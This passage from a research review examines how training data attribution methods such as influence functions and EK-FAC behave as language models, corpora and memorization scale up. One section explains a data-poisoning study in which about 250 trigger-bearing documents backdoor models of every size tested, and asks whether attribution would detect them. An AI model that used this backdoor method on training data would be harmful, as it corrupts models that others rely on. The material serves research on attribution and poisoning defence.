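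This limits what we can conclude from the most recent compression results on large models. In *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) choose which directions to keep instead of mixing them all at random. They use EK-FAC to find a promising set, refine it using the training gradients, and store only the sign of each resulting number, along with a shared scale for each layer. Using one bit per number lets them keep many more directions in the same amount of storage.

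On GPT-2, the method predicted the results of retraining better than other compression methods that used sixteen times as much storage. On fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 kilobytes per example and stayed competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much. At 32 billion parameters, a full gradient for one example would take about 64 gigabytes.

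For the OLMo models, however, Heo and colleagues compared the compressed scores with uncompressed EK-FAC scores and did not retrain the models. The result is good evidence that compression can work at 32 billion parameters, but it provides no evidence about whether EK-FAC itself is accurate at that size.

### Do wider and deeper networks give worse estimates?

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) reported in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* that estimates worsen as networks grow, and researchers have disagreed about this since. They first tested networks trained on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, that were small enough to calculate curvature exactly. As they increased the width from 8 to 50, the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects fell from 0.82 to 0.56. It also fell considerably as they increased the depth to 8 layers. The largest curvature rose with depth, and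 they suggested that this made the straight-line approximation less accurate.

The training method mattered at least as much. In one small network, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, and 0.51 without it.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different random starting points and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of statistical testing. They also argued that the usual way of measuring an example's true effect, which is to remove it and continue training from the finished model, is unreliable. On harder problems, this training can lead to a different solution, and the measured effect then has little to do with the removed example.

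Their objection weakens the evidence from Iris, but it doesn't show that size is harmless. Epifano and colleagues calculated influence using only the last layer's parameters, which could hide problems that arise between layers. When they moved to larger image datasets and networks, accuracy fell sharply as parameter count rose, and only the smallest network had a significant correlation. Size, architecture and task difficulty all changed in that comparison, and the measured effects may have been unreliable.

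The four studies of small networks give different answers partly because they measured different things:

| Study | Wider networks | Deeper networks |
|---|---|---|
| Basu and colleagues | lower correlation with retraining | lower correlation with retraining |
| Epifano and colleagues | no significant effect on Iris | no significant effect on Iris |
| Bae and colleagues | smaller linearization error | no strong effect on any of the five parts |
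| Hong and colleagues | little change in LDS | lower LDS |

Hong and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on depth, because they averaged over many retrained models and removed half the data at a time, which makes the effects easier to detect. The evidence that width alone causes problems is weak. Large language models are both wider and deeper than small ones, so these results don't give a clear prediction for them.

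### Evidence from language models

Some errors have little to do with model size. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies methods that follow an example's effect through the training run. Many of these methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its gradient. If two parameters have gradients of 100 and 1, plain gradient descent moves the first a hundred times as far, while AdamW may move them about equally. A formula based on plain gradient descent can therefore give a wrong estimate of an example's effect.

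Deng and colleagues derived a formula for AdamW and compared both formulas with real effects. They measured these by removing an example from a single training step and repeating the rest of the run unchanged. The rank correlations were:

| Model | Learning rate | Plain formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
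| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Matching the optimizer roughly doubled the correlation in most of these cases. The larger model had lower correlations, even at lower learning rates, as we would expect if accuracy fell with size. But the task could also explain the difference, because the Llama model was trained to follow instructions, while GPT-2 was pretrained further on Wikipedia text.

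In smaller image models, most of the error that remained after matching the optimizer came from the straight-line approximation. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. Developers usually train larger models at lower learning rates but for more steps, so the two effects push the error in opposite directions.

Researchers can also test influence estimates less directly, by using them to deliberately change a model's behaviour. Infusion, a method published by Rosser and colleagues in 2026, uses influence functions to choose and alter training examples so that the trained model behaves in a particular way. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, it worked reliably only on vision models, and its effects on transformers and language models weakened with longer training. This result is discouraging for influence functions on language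 models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of model size. A method like this can also fail when the influence estimates are accurate, because text is harder to alter in small steps than an image.

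## What do longer training and larger corpora change?

As a training corpus grows, the effect of one ordinary document soon becomes too small to measure by retraining. Attribution methods' rankings may degrade less. A few hundred documents that share an unusual pattern can still change a model's behavior, even in a very large corpus.

Corpus size causes two separate problems. Each document has less weight in training, and the attribution method has more documents to search.

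### Less weight for each document

Training reduces the average loss over all N documents, so each document has a weight of 1/N. Going from 5 million documents to 10 billion cuts that weight 2,000-fold. If nothing else changes, the influence formula predicts that the effect of deleting a document falls by the same factor. If removing a web page from the small corpus made "USA" 1% less probable, removing it from the large one would make "USA" only 0.0005% less probable.

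The factor 1/N alone doesn't change the ranking of documents, because it multiplies every document's score, including any error in it. Dilution also matters less for questions about kinds of text than about individual documents. If one document in 10,000 describes an American college, the small corpus has 500 such documents and the large one has a million, but as a group they have the same share of the loss in both.

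Dilution becomes a problem when someone tries to check the scores, because random differences between training runs don't shrink in proportion to 1/N.

### More documents to search

Suppose an attribution method gives each irrelevant document a score of zero plus a random error, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of n such errors is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations. That is 5.6 for 5 million documents and 6.8 for 10 billion. (The formula slightly overstates the average maximum, which is about 5.2 and 6.5.)

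A search over 2,000 times more documents needs a signal only about a quarter stronger, but that difference can still decide whether a relevant document is found. If a relevant document scores 6 standard deviations above the average irrelevant document, the chance that any irrelevant document outscores it is about 0.5% in the small corpus, but about ten would outscore it in the large one.

Real influence scores don't follow a normal distribution. Grosse and colleagues looked at the 500 highest scores among 5 million passages, using their 52-billion-parameter model. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores better than the six other distributions they tried. Under a power law, the share of passages that score above x falls as x^−α, which is far slower than the normal curve. For the query about consenting to be shut down, the fitted α was 2.28. If the same law continued, scanning 2,000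 times as many passages would raise the top score at least 2,000^(1/2.28) times, or about 28-fold. (The paper defines α in two ways, and the other definition gives a larger factor.)

How this affects accuracy depends on where the high scores come from. If they reflect real influence, the most important passages stand out, and a partial search will miss many of the best ones. If they come from errors in the method, false matches will grow just as fast, and a larger search will be much less reliable than the normal calculation suggests. The PBRF check can't distinguish between these explanations, because a random sample of 500 passages would usually contain none from the top 0.01%, where Grosse and colleagues fitted the power law.

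They also found that influence was concentrated, but still spread across more than a handful of passages. With their 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages held between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. In a scan of 5 million passages, the top 1% is 50,000 passages. A list of the ten highest-scoring documents may therefore leave out most of the passages that influenced the model's answer, even if every score on it is right.

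### Changing one row of one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of a single training example directly. They trained the smallest GPT-2 from scratch 32 times on 2.5 billion tokens of web text. At step 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the training batch with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage. The passage was one of three:

- a true account of Jimmie Nicol, who briefly replaced Ringo Starr as the Beatles' drummer in 1964
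- an invented account of a Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington
- random keyboard characters

A fourth model, the twin, kept the original row. All four versions were run with the same eight random seeds. For each seed, the four models were bit-for-bit identical before the change and trained on the same data in the same order afterward.

Speck and Shepard tested whether a model had learned the Harrington passage by comparing it with the model that had seen the Nicol passage instead, and vice versa. The gains below are in nats per token. A gain of 0.04 makes each token about 4% more probable on average.

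| Passage | Gain 50 steps later | Gain at the end | Minimum detectable effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented (Harrington) | 0.039 | 0.010 (p = 0.25) | 0.025 |
| True (Nicol) | 0.044 | −0.009 (p = 0.71) | 0.079 |

After 50 steps, the gain was positive for both passages with all eight seeds. At the end of training, the experiment detected no gain for either. The effect almost certainly shrank for the Harrington passage, because the original gain was well above the minimum detectable effect (the smallest effect that the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting). For the Nicol passage, the original gain was below the minimum detectable effect, so the experiment could have missed an effect that hadn't faded at all.

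Even the more sensitive of these tests could have missed lasting effects of the size that attribution methods usually rank. A gain of 0.025 nats per token adds up to almost 5 nats over the whole passage, while Grosse and colleagues rarely found a score above 0.1 nats for a whole completion.

The change also came early, after 2% of training, and 9,335 more steps followed it. The effect of a document seen near the end has much less time to fade, although the learning rate by then is only a tenth of its peak. Speck and Shepard tested only one injection point, so the experiment doesn't show how long the effect of a later passage would last. They also added the passage tests after seeing their main results, which concerned the models' weights.

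Those results also show a further difficulty with checking attribution by retraining. Changing one row moved the final weights by 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Random characters moved them about as far as English prose did, so the distance depended little on what the row contained. The models' behaviour differed much less. When Speck and Shepard blended the weights of a changed model and its twin, the loss rose at most 0.15 nats above a straight line between the two models' losses, compared with 4.9 nats for models with different seeds.

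The drift was still large enough to be mistaken for learning. At the end of training, models that had seen one of the passages differed from their twins by 0.052 nats per token on a passage they had never seen. This was more than models had learned from either passage after 50 steps. An ordinary leave-one-out comparison, with and without the example, would have counted this difference as an effect of the example. Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't remove all the noise from a retraining test.

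### Random variation between runs

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each trained model as a random draw from the distribution of models that the same data could produce. They define a document's influence as the change in that distribution when the document is removed. They argue that this explains why influence functions often seem to fail leave-one-out tests. The estimates may be right about the average effect, but the effect is so small compared with the variation between runs that a few retrained models can't reveal it.

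Suppose removing a document changes the average loss on a query by δ, while the loss varies between training runs with standard deviation σ. Detecting the change with 80% probability takes about 16σ²/δ² runs with the document and as many without it. If δ equals σ, about 16 runs of each kind are enough. If the corpus then grows 2,000-fold, and δ shrinks in proportion while σ stays the same, the test needs about 64 million runs of each kind.

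This noise also limits how accurate any method can appear. If λ, the ratio of the variance from randomness to the variance from the data, is 10,000, then by the formula from Vary and colleagues, a perfect method tested with single runs would have a measured correlation of only 0.01.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) removes half the documents at once, which reduces dilution but doesn't eliminate it. If documents have independent effects that shrink as 1/N, the variance of their sum over a random half also shrinks as 1/N, so a corpus 2,000 times larger would raise λ 2,000-fold. Starting from the 0.39 that Vary and colleagues measured for GPT-2, λ would reach 780, and a perfect method would score about 0.04 with single runs. The actual fall may be smaller if influence is heavy-tailed, so that a few documents account for much of the variation, or if larger models vary less between runs. Still,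 a low LDS on a huge corpus could reflect the limits of the test more than flaws in the method.

Removing all the text on one subject gives a stronger signal, because the subject's share of the corpus doesn't have to shrink as the corpus grows. But this test measures the effect of the whole group of documents and reveals little about which ones mattered.

Averaging over training runs can also hide an effect. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run. The usual LDS compares average effects, so finding such a point does not raise a method's score. Their experiments used small regression tasks and handwritten digits, and it is unknown how common these points are in language-model training.

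*f-INE* (2025) reports that influence functions, TRAK and TracIn (which adds up gradient products over saved checkpoints) all give noticeably different attribution scores when only the order of the training data changes. Researchers with only one finished frontier model can't average out this variation across training runs.

Longer training may improve influence functions in one respect, by bringing their estimates closer to those from differentiating through the training run, as the SOURCE formula suggested. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove this under certain conditions, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat, and they don't assume constant curvature. On a small regression task, the correlation between the two sets of estimates reached about 90%. The proof requires training to settle into a local minimum, which developers of large language models don't aim for. It also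 covers only the agreement between two calculations, both of which may differ from the results of retraining.

### Influence changes during training

An influence function gives each document one score, regardless of when the model saw it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) show in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that the same example can help at one stage of training and do harm at another. They trained a small network to list the properties of animals and plants. While the network was first learning to tell animals from plants, the example "dog" improved its answers about "sparrow". Later, while it was learning to tell mammals from birds, "dog" made those answers worse. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern.

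Their explanation uses Bayesian influence functions, which compare losses across slightly altered copies of the model. While a model is moving from one kind of solution to another, some copies belong to each. If a share p has the new solution, the move adds a term to the covariance equal to

p(1 − p) × (change in loss on example 1) × (change in loss on example 2)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the copies are evenly split and about 0.05 when 95% are on one side. Influence can therefore peak during the transition and fall afterwards, and a calculation on the finished model would not show the peak.

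Lee and colleagues found similar changes in a 14-million-parameter language model. Very early in training, learning opening brackets helped the model learn closing brackets and vice versa, but the two soon began to interfere with each other. They then tested the effect of timing directly on a 3-million-parameter model, using text in which a sequence of tokens repeats. Models learn to continue such repetitions by forming components called induction heads, which appeared after about 7,000 steps in the normal run. Giving the repeated tokens four times their usual weight for 500 steps, starting at step 4,000 or 5,000, made the heads appear as early as step 5,000. Doing the same near the start of training delayed the heads or prevented stable ones from forming.

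These experiments used tiny models, but there is some evidence from larger ones. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) studied six sizes of Pythia, a public model family with 154 saved checkpoints per run. The models ranged from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on 300 billion tokens. The paper defines an example's contribution as how much its update reduces the squared distance between the current parameters and the final ones. For example, if a single parameter is at 0 and its final value is 10, an update of +1 cuts the squared distance from 100 to 81, a contribution of 19. An update of −1 raises it to 121, a contribution of −21.

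In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of examples moved the model away from its final parameters, but by the end 8–10% did. Among the top contributors, literary text was relatively more prominent early in training, and scientific and technical text later. The pattern was broadly similar at all six model sizes, though several shifts came earlier in larger models. A small model might therefore show which kinds of text matter at each stage of a large model's training, but not exactly when those stages occur.

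However, distance to the final parameters is a doubtful measure of influence on behaviour. Speck and Shepard found that a single row of random characters could move the final weights a long way while barely changing what the model did. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured influence on the loss for particular subjects, the shift from literary to technical text did not appear consistently. They also had to estimate contributions from widely spaced checkpoints. They compared these estimates with exact values only in the 70-million-parameter model, where the rank correlation was 0.59 early in training and 0.95 late in training.

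When Sindlinger and colleagues trained on more text, K-FAC found fewer relevant sentences for reflexives. One possible reason is that influence from early in training left little trace in the final gradients. Methods such as SOURCE, which combine several checkpoints, could recover some of this influence. But Lee and colleagues point out that opposite effects from different stages of training can cancel in the total. A document that strongly affected how the model developed could then get a score near zero.

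### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) show in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small set of documents can matter even when diluted in a large corpus. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document consisted of a piece of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, and was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

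The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn a pattern, which could have offset the dilution. But the attack also worked about equally well when Souly and colleagues kept the model size fixed and halved or doubled the amount of clean text. In a separate fine-tuning test of an 8-billion-parameter model, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

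Unlike ordinary documents, the poisoned documents all train the model toward the same behavior, so their updates add up. Their trigger also hardly ever appears in clean text, so little else in the corpus counteracts those updates.

The calculation used earlier for SOURCE shows the second difference most clearly. Each later training step multiplies the effect of an update by 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature. If ordinary text reduces an effect by 0.1% per step, less than 0.01% of it remains after 9,335 steps. If ordinary text doesn't reduce the effect, h is close to zero and the effect stays. The total then depends on how many times the model has seen the pattern, not on how much other text came in between. In practice, some fading does occur. When Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, further training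 on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

The poisoning result doesn't show that one ordinary document can matter in a large run. The Harrington passage also had an unusual subject, but the model saw it only once, and much of it was ordinary English about the Beatles, so later training on other documents could easily overwrite what the model learned from it. The 250 poisoned documents together control how the model responds to the trigger, but each one's leave-one-out score could be close to zero, as with duplicate sentences, because the other 249 teach the same thing. Memorized text raises a similar problem because it often appears in many copies.

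Influence functions may also underestimate the influence of such documents more as the corpus grows. When only the 250 documents determine what follows the trigger, the curvature in that direction comes from them alone, so in the average loss over N documents it is proportional to 250/N. Dividing a document's weight of 1/N by a curvature of 250/N gives 1/250, so in principle dilution doesn't change the estimate. But damping, which is added to the curvature, doesn't shrink with N, so the estimate falls as the corpus grows. With damping of 10⁻⁶, it is still about 0.004 for 5 million documents, but about 0.0001 for 10 billion.

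Grosse and colleagues set the damping for each layer to a tenth of its average curvature, and a direction that only 250 documents determine would probably have far less curvature than that. Their method might therefore find poisoned documents easily in a small corpus but miss them in a large one, even though the attack works equally well in both. Souly and colleagues didn't compute attribution scores, but researchers could test this prediction on models like theirs because they would know which documents caused the behaviour.

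## Does memorization in small models predict memorization in large ones?

A large model usually memorizes whatever a smaller model memorized from the same text, along with many passages the smaller one did not. The sources of a memorized output are easier to find than those of most other outputs, so an attribution method can seem to improve with scale only because the large model has memorized more of the test queries.

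### Two definitions of memorization

Verbatim memorization concerns the text a model outputs. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) define a string as extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prompt in the training data and the model, given that prompt and picking the most likely token at each step, reproduces the string exactly.

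Counterfactual memorization concerns cause and effect. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it for a training example x as

mem(x) = (expected performance on x when the training set includes x) − (expected performance on x when it does not)

Each expectation averages over random training subsets and the randomness of training. Performance is the share of tokens that the model predicts correctly. If models trained on a news story correctly predict 70% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 45%, its counterfactual memorization is 0.25.

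The influence of x on another text x′ has the same formula as counterfactual memorization, except that performance is measured on x′ instead of x. Counterfactual memorization is therefore an example's influence on itself. Zhang and colleagues estimated it for about two million documents at once. They trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. For each document, they compared the roughly 100 models trained on it with the 300 or so that were not.

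Verbatim memorization rises with duplication, while counterfactual memorization tends to fall. If a story has five copies and each model trains on a random quarter of the data, a model trained without one copy still has a 68% chance of training on at least one of the others, so leaving out that copy makes little difference. Among news stories with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.39 between the number of near-duplicates and counterfactual memorization.

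Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured two kinds of memorization on the same data. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 times on random halves of 1,500 question-and-answer records, some unique and others in five nearly identical versions. A record's influence on itself averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-copies. Yet the model's answers matched the training text much more closely for records with near-copies (a similarity score of 0.36, against 0.07 for unique records).

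### Why memorized outputs are easier to trace

A few documents account for most of the influence on a memorized output. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, no single training document had a noticeable influence on most validation texts. The exceptions usually had a near-copy in the training set, such as another website's version of the same news report. In Meeus and colleagues' study, the largest influence on a unique record was on average 9.1 times the second largest. For records with near-copies, the ratio was only 1.3, but in the example they plotted, the five largest influences came from the five versions of the record.

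Suppose a method's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If one document raises the log-probability of the output by 1, its score will be about ten standard deviations above those of irrelevant documents. If 1,000 documents each raise it by 0.001, the total effect is the same, but each document's score will average only a hundredth of a standard deviation above those of irrelevant documents, so the method can't reliably pick them out.

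Gradients also differ between memorized and unmemorized sequences. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared each sequence's loss gradient with the parameter update that training on the same sequence would cause. In a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.3 to 0.4 for memorized sequences that occurred more than five times in the corpus, about 0.25 for rarer memorized sequences, and about 0.18 for unmemorized ones. Gradient-based attribution relies on this kind of alignment. When Grosse and colleagues used famous passages as queries, the highest-scoring training sequences contained the exact text.

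But an output whose sources are easy to find can be a bad test case for other measures. If the model already gives a memorized answer a probability of 0.99, the tail-patch test can raise it by at most 0.01, however relevant the passage is. The LDS can be uninformative when a text is heavily duplicated. If the corpus contains 16 copies, a random half will nearly always include between 4 and 12 of them. That may be enough for every retrained model to memorize the text, in which case the models would hardly differ.

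### How much more do large models memorize?

Carlini and colleagues tested four GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on text from their training corpus. They chose the sample to cover many levels of duplication and many prompt lengths, and found three trends:

- A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of extractable sequences by 19 percentage points.
- The share rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies.
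- Longer prompts revealed more. The largest model reproduced 33% of sequences after 50 tokens of context and 65% after 450.

To test whether larger models complete more sequences only because they are better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on a different corpus. It completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

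Observational studies like this one can't fully separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself, since the most repeated passages may also be the simplest. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) addressed this by inserting book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training text and randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter model showed measurable memorization at fewer copies than the smaller one. With the number of copies fixed, the larger corpus weakened memorization on nearly all tasks.

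Frontier models combine more parameters with far more text, and these have opposite effects on memorization. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared six model families with up to 32 billion parameters. Within a family, memorization rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Between families it differed by up to a hundredfold, much more than the two- to fivefold differences that Carlini and colleagues saw within a family. So measuring memorization in a small model does little to predict how much a large model from another family will memorize.

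The kind of text that models memorize also changes with size. Code and other structured text made up most of what the Pythia models memorized, but the share of ordinary prose grew from 5.5% at 1 billion parameters to 8.6% at 12 billion. In the OpenLLaMA family, that share grew from 22% at 3 billion to 28% at 13 billion. *Memorization in Language Models through the Lens of Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) reports that, among sequences with 10 to 100 copies, small models memorized slightly more of the structurally complex ones than of the simpler ones, but larger models did not.

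### Which sequences will a larger model memorize?

In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) used small Pythia models to predict which sequences the 12-billion-parameter model had memorized. All the models saw the same data in the same order. A sequence counted as memorized if the model reproduced 32 tokens exactly after a 32-token prompt. Precision is the share of the small model's memorized sequences that the large model also memorized. Recall is the share of the large model's memorized sequences that the small model also memorized. The last column is recall divided by precision.

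| Predictor | Precision | Recall | Sequences memorized, relative to the 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.956 | 0.197 | 21% |
| 410 million | 0.940 | 0.401 | 43% |
| 1 billion | 0.931 | 0.512 | 55% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.909 | 0.658 | 72% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.884 | 0.795 | 90% |

Biderman and colleagues concluded that small models are not viable predictors, because a developer who wants to keep private text out of a model's outputs needs high recall. Recall is low because the smallest model memorized only about a fifth as many sequences as the largest (last column), so its recall could not have exceeded 0.21 even if every prediction had been right. The largest model memorized most of the easy sequences that the smallest did, and many more.

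Part of the disagreement may come from labeling each sequence as either memorized or not. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10–20% of the sequences listed as memorized, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. A sequence is also labeled as not memorized if a small model gets 31 of 32 tokens right, even though that result is fairly strong evidence that a larger model will memorize it.

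Average memorization is easier to predict. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) estimated counterfactual memorization in Pythia without retraining. It measured how much a model improved on a batch after training on it, then subtracted the improvement on held-out text over the same period. If the log-probability of the batch rises by 10 and that of the held-out text by 3, training on the batch accounts for 7. Larger models memorized more strongly and for longer, but the pattern during training was stable enough across sizes to predict from smaller models. The method gives only batch averages, so it doesn't show which sequences in a batch the model memorized.

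Eichin and colleagues predicted the memorization of individual sequences more successfully, but they used early checkpoints of the same model instead of a smaller model. After about 7% of training, a simple classifier using only the loss could predict with 84% accuracy which sequences the finished 1-billion-parameter model would memorize. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell to 77% because larger models also have a low loss on text they haven't memorized. Adding measures of gradient alignment and sensitivity raised accuracy to 88%.

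Their sample had only 128 sequences, half of them memorized. Memorized sequences make up a much smaller share of a real corpus. If the share is 1%, a classifier that is right 88% of the time on both memorized and non-memorized sequences would correctly flag 88 of every 10,000 sequences and wrongly flag 1,188. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes predicting individual memorized sequences as still an open problem.

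### Rare tasks and general rules

A larger model may also stop depending on particular examples because it has learned the rule behind them. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied when this happens. They trained models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text mixed with two invented tasks, comparison and modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). The tasks used 100 arbitrary tokens in place of numbers. For each task, the researchers drew the training problems from half of the 10,000 possible ones and used the other half to test whether the model had learned the rule. They varied how often the problems appeared in training, from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches.

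Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. On modular addition, some models first fitted the training problems and later began to solve unseen ones, a delayed jump known as grokking. This happened only in larger models and only when the task was fairly frequent.

The researchers explain the effect of size with a simplified model that has room for N features. It keeps those with the highest utility, which is a task's frequency times the feature's importance to that task. Suppose a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and each task's features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The common task's first four features have utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11 and 0.059, all above the rare task's best, 0.05. A model with room for only four features therefore learns nothing about the rare task, whose first feature is the fifth to be learned.

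A model has to retain what it learns from rare examples long enough to build on it. In a small model, updates from common text keep overwriting what it learned from rare examples. A large model has already learned the common text well, so those updates are weaker. Huang and colleagues compared gradients in models with 20 million, 300 million and 1 billion parameters. In the smallest, the gradient from ordinary text had an average cosine similarity of 0.10 with the direction that helps the comparison task, and the similarity varied widely between batches. In the largest, the similarity was close to zero. Giving a model 100 problems every 100 batches also worked less well than giving it one per batch, though the total was the same.

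They suggest that memorization can support generalization by keeping examples available until a pattern emerges. The grokking result fits this, but it comes from one artificial task. They also did not test models trained on unusually large amounts of data for their size. Eichin and colleagues found that, in Pythia, much of the memorization developed before or alongside basic grammatical ability. This timing doesn't show that one caused the other.

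A training example could therefore matter differently at three model sizes. The smallest model might forget it, a larger one might memorize it, and a still larger one might combine it with thousands of others into a rule. Attribution scores from the smallest model would miss the example's importance to the two larger models. The example's effect would be hardest to trace in the largest model, because influence on the rule is spread over so many examples.

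### When the queries change and the method doesn't

Suppose an attribution method finds a true source for 60% of memorized queries and 20% of other queries, regardless of model size. If a small model has memorized 10% of the test queries, the method's overall success rate is 24%. If a large model has memorized 40%, the rate is 36%. The method appears 50% better on the large model only because that model has memorized more of the queries.

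The mix can also hide a real decline. If the method finds sources for only 50% and 10% of the two kinds of query on the large model, the average is 26%, still slightly above the small model's 24%. Dagli and colleagues reported nearly flat LDS figures across four model sizes, which could hide such a decline. In a tail-patch test, the bias could go the other way, because memorized answers leave little room for improvement.

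Even when the queries are the same at every size, a large model may have memorized one that a small model has not, so researchers need to label each query separately for each model, with a fixed prompt length. They can run the prompts through a model trained on other text, as Carlini and colleagues did with GPT-2, and set aside any that it completes. A graded score is safer than an exact match, but it can still miss memorized content. The Hubble models, for example, could reproduce personal details from biographies that appeared in their training data only in paraphrase. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) proposes another way to label outputs without training many models.

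Based on the Pythia results, researchers could sort the queries into three groups: those both models have memorized, those only the large model has memorized, and those neither has. Very few are memorized by the small model alone. A drop in accuracy within the first or last group is much better evidence that the method itself has got worse. The middle group shows what happens when the model's way of producing an answer changes. To get an overall figure, researchers can give the groups the same weights at every model size. In the example of the hidden decline, weighting memorized queries at 25% and others at 75% gives 30% for the small model and 20% for the large one.

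The first group will contain mostly short, simple or heavily repeated text, so balancing the queries by number of copies also helps. Random sampling rarely finds enough repeated passages for this. Carlini and colleagues instead drew 1,000 sequences for each range of duplication and each length.

The Hubble models would suit such a test well, because Wei and colleagues inserted each text a known, randomly chosen number of times. Researchers could run one attribution method on the 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and compare its accuracy on texts with 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 copies. They could check whether the method finds the copies without retraining the models, but they would need to retrain them to measure what each copy contributed.

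## Do larger models draw on more abstract training examples?

Influence functions suggest that small language models learn to produce an output mainly from passages that share its words, while larger models learn from passages that share its meaning. This pattern is plausible, and more than one study has reported something like it. But the studies of the largest models relied on EK-FAC, whose accuracy at that size is uncertain, and they did not test the pattern by changing the pretraining data.

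### From 810 million to 52 billion parameters

Grosse and colleagues gave the same queries to models of different sizes and read the training passages with the highest influence. In a query they call "trade", a user tells an AI assistant that it has separate modules for helpfulness and harmlessness, and asks whether the two should take turns giving way to each other. The assistant rejects the idea, partly because it would encourage "a race to the bottom". For the 810-million-parameter model, the top passage was a comment about parody and misinformation that happened to contain the same phrase. For the 52-billion-parameter model, it was a discussion of how to design an AI agent's goals, for instance so that a cleaning robot doesn't damage the floor while trying new methods.

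Another query was an arithmetic problem about a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. The small model's passage came from a legal dispute over the clips that hold up an elevator car. The large model's top passage was a solution to a trigonometry problem, and its second was a calculation of the average number of friends in a small group.

The top passages for simple factual queries changed much less with model size. For the query that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, both models' top passages contained the answer. The same was often true of other simple facts at every model size.

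Grosse and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the passages. They took the ten most influential English passages for each of two queries, translated the queries into Korean and Turkish, and recalculated the passages' influence. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size. An English passage shares few words with a Korean query, so shared wording can't explain much of this.

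### Procedures and facts at 7 and 35 billion parameters

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied EK-FAC to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. The researchers scored a sample of five million documents for 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematics problems per model.

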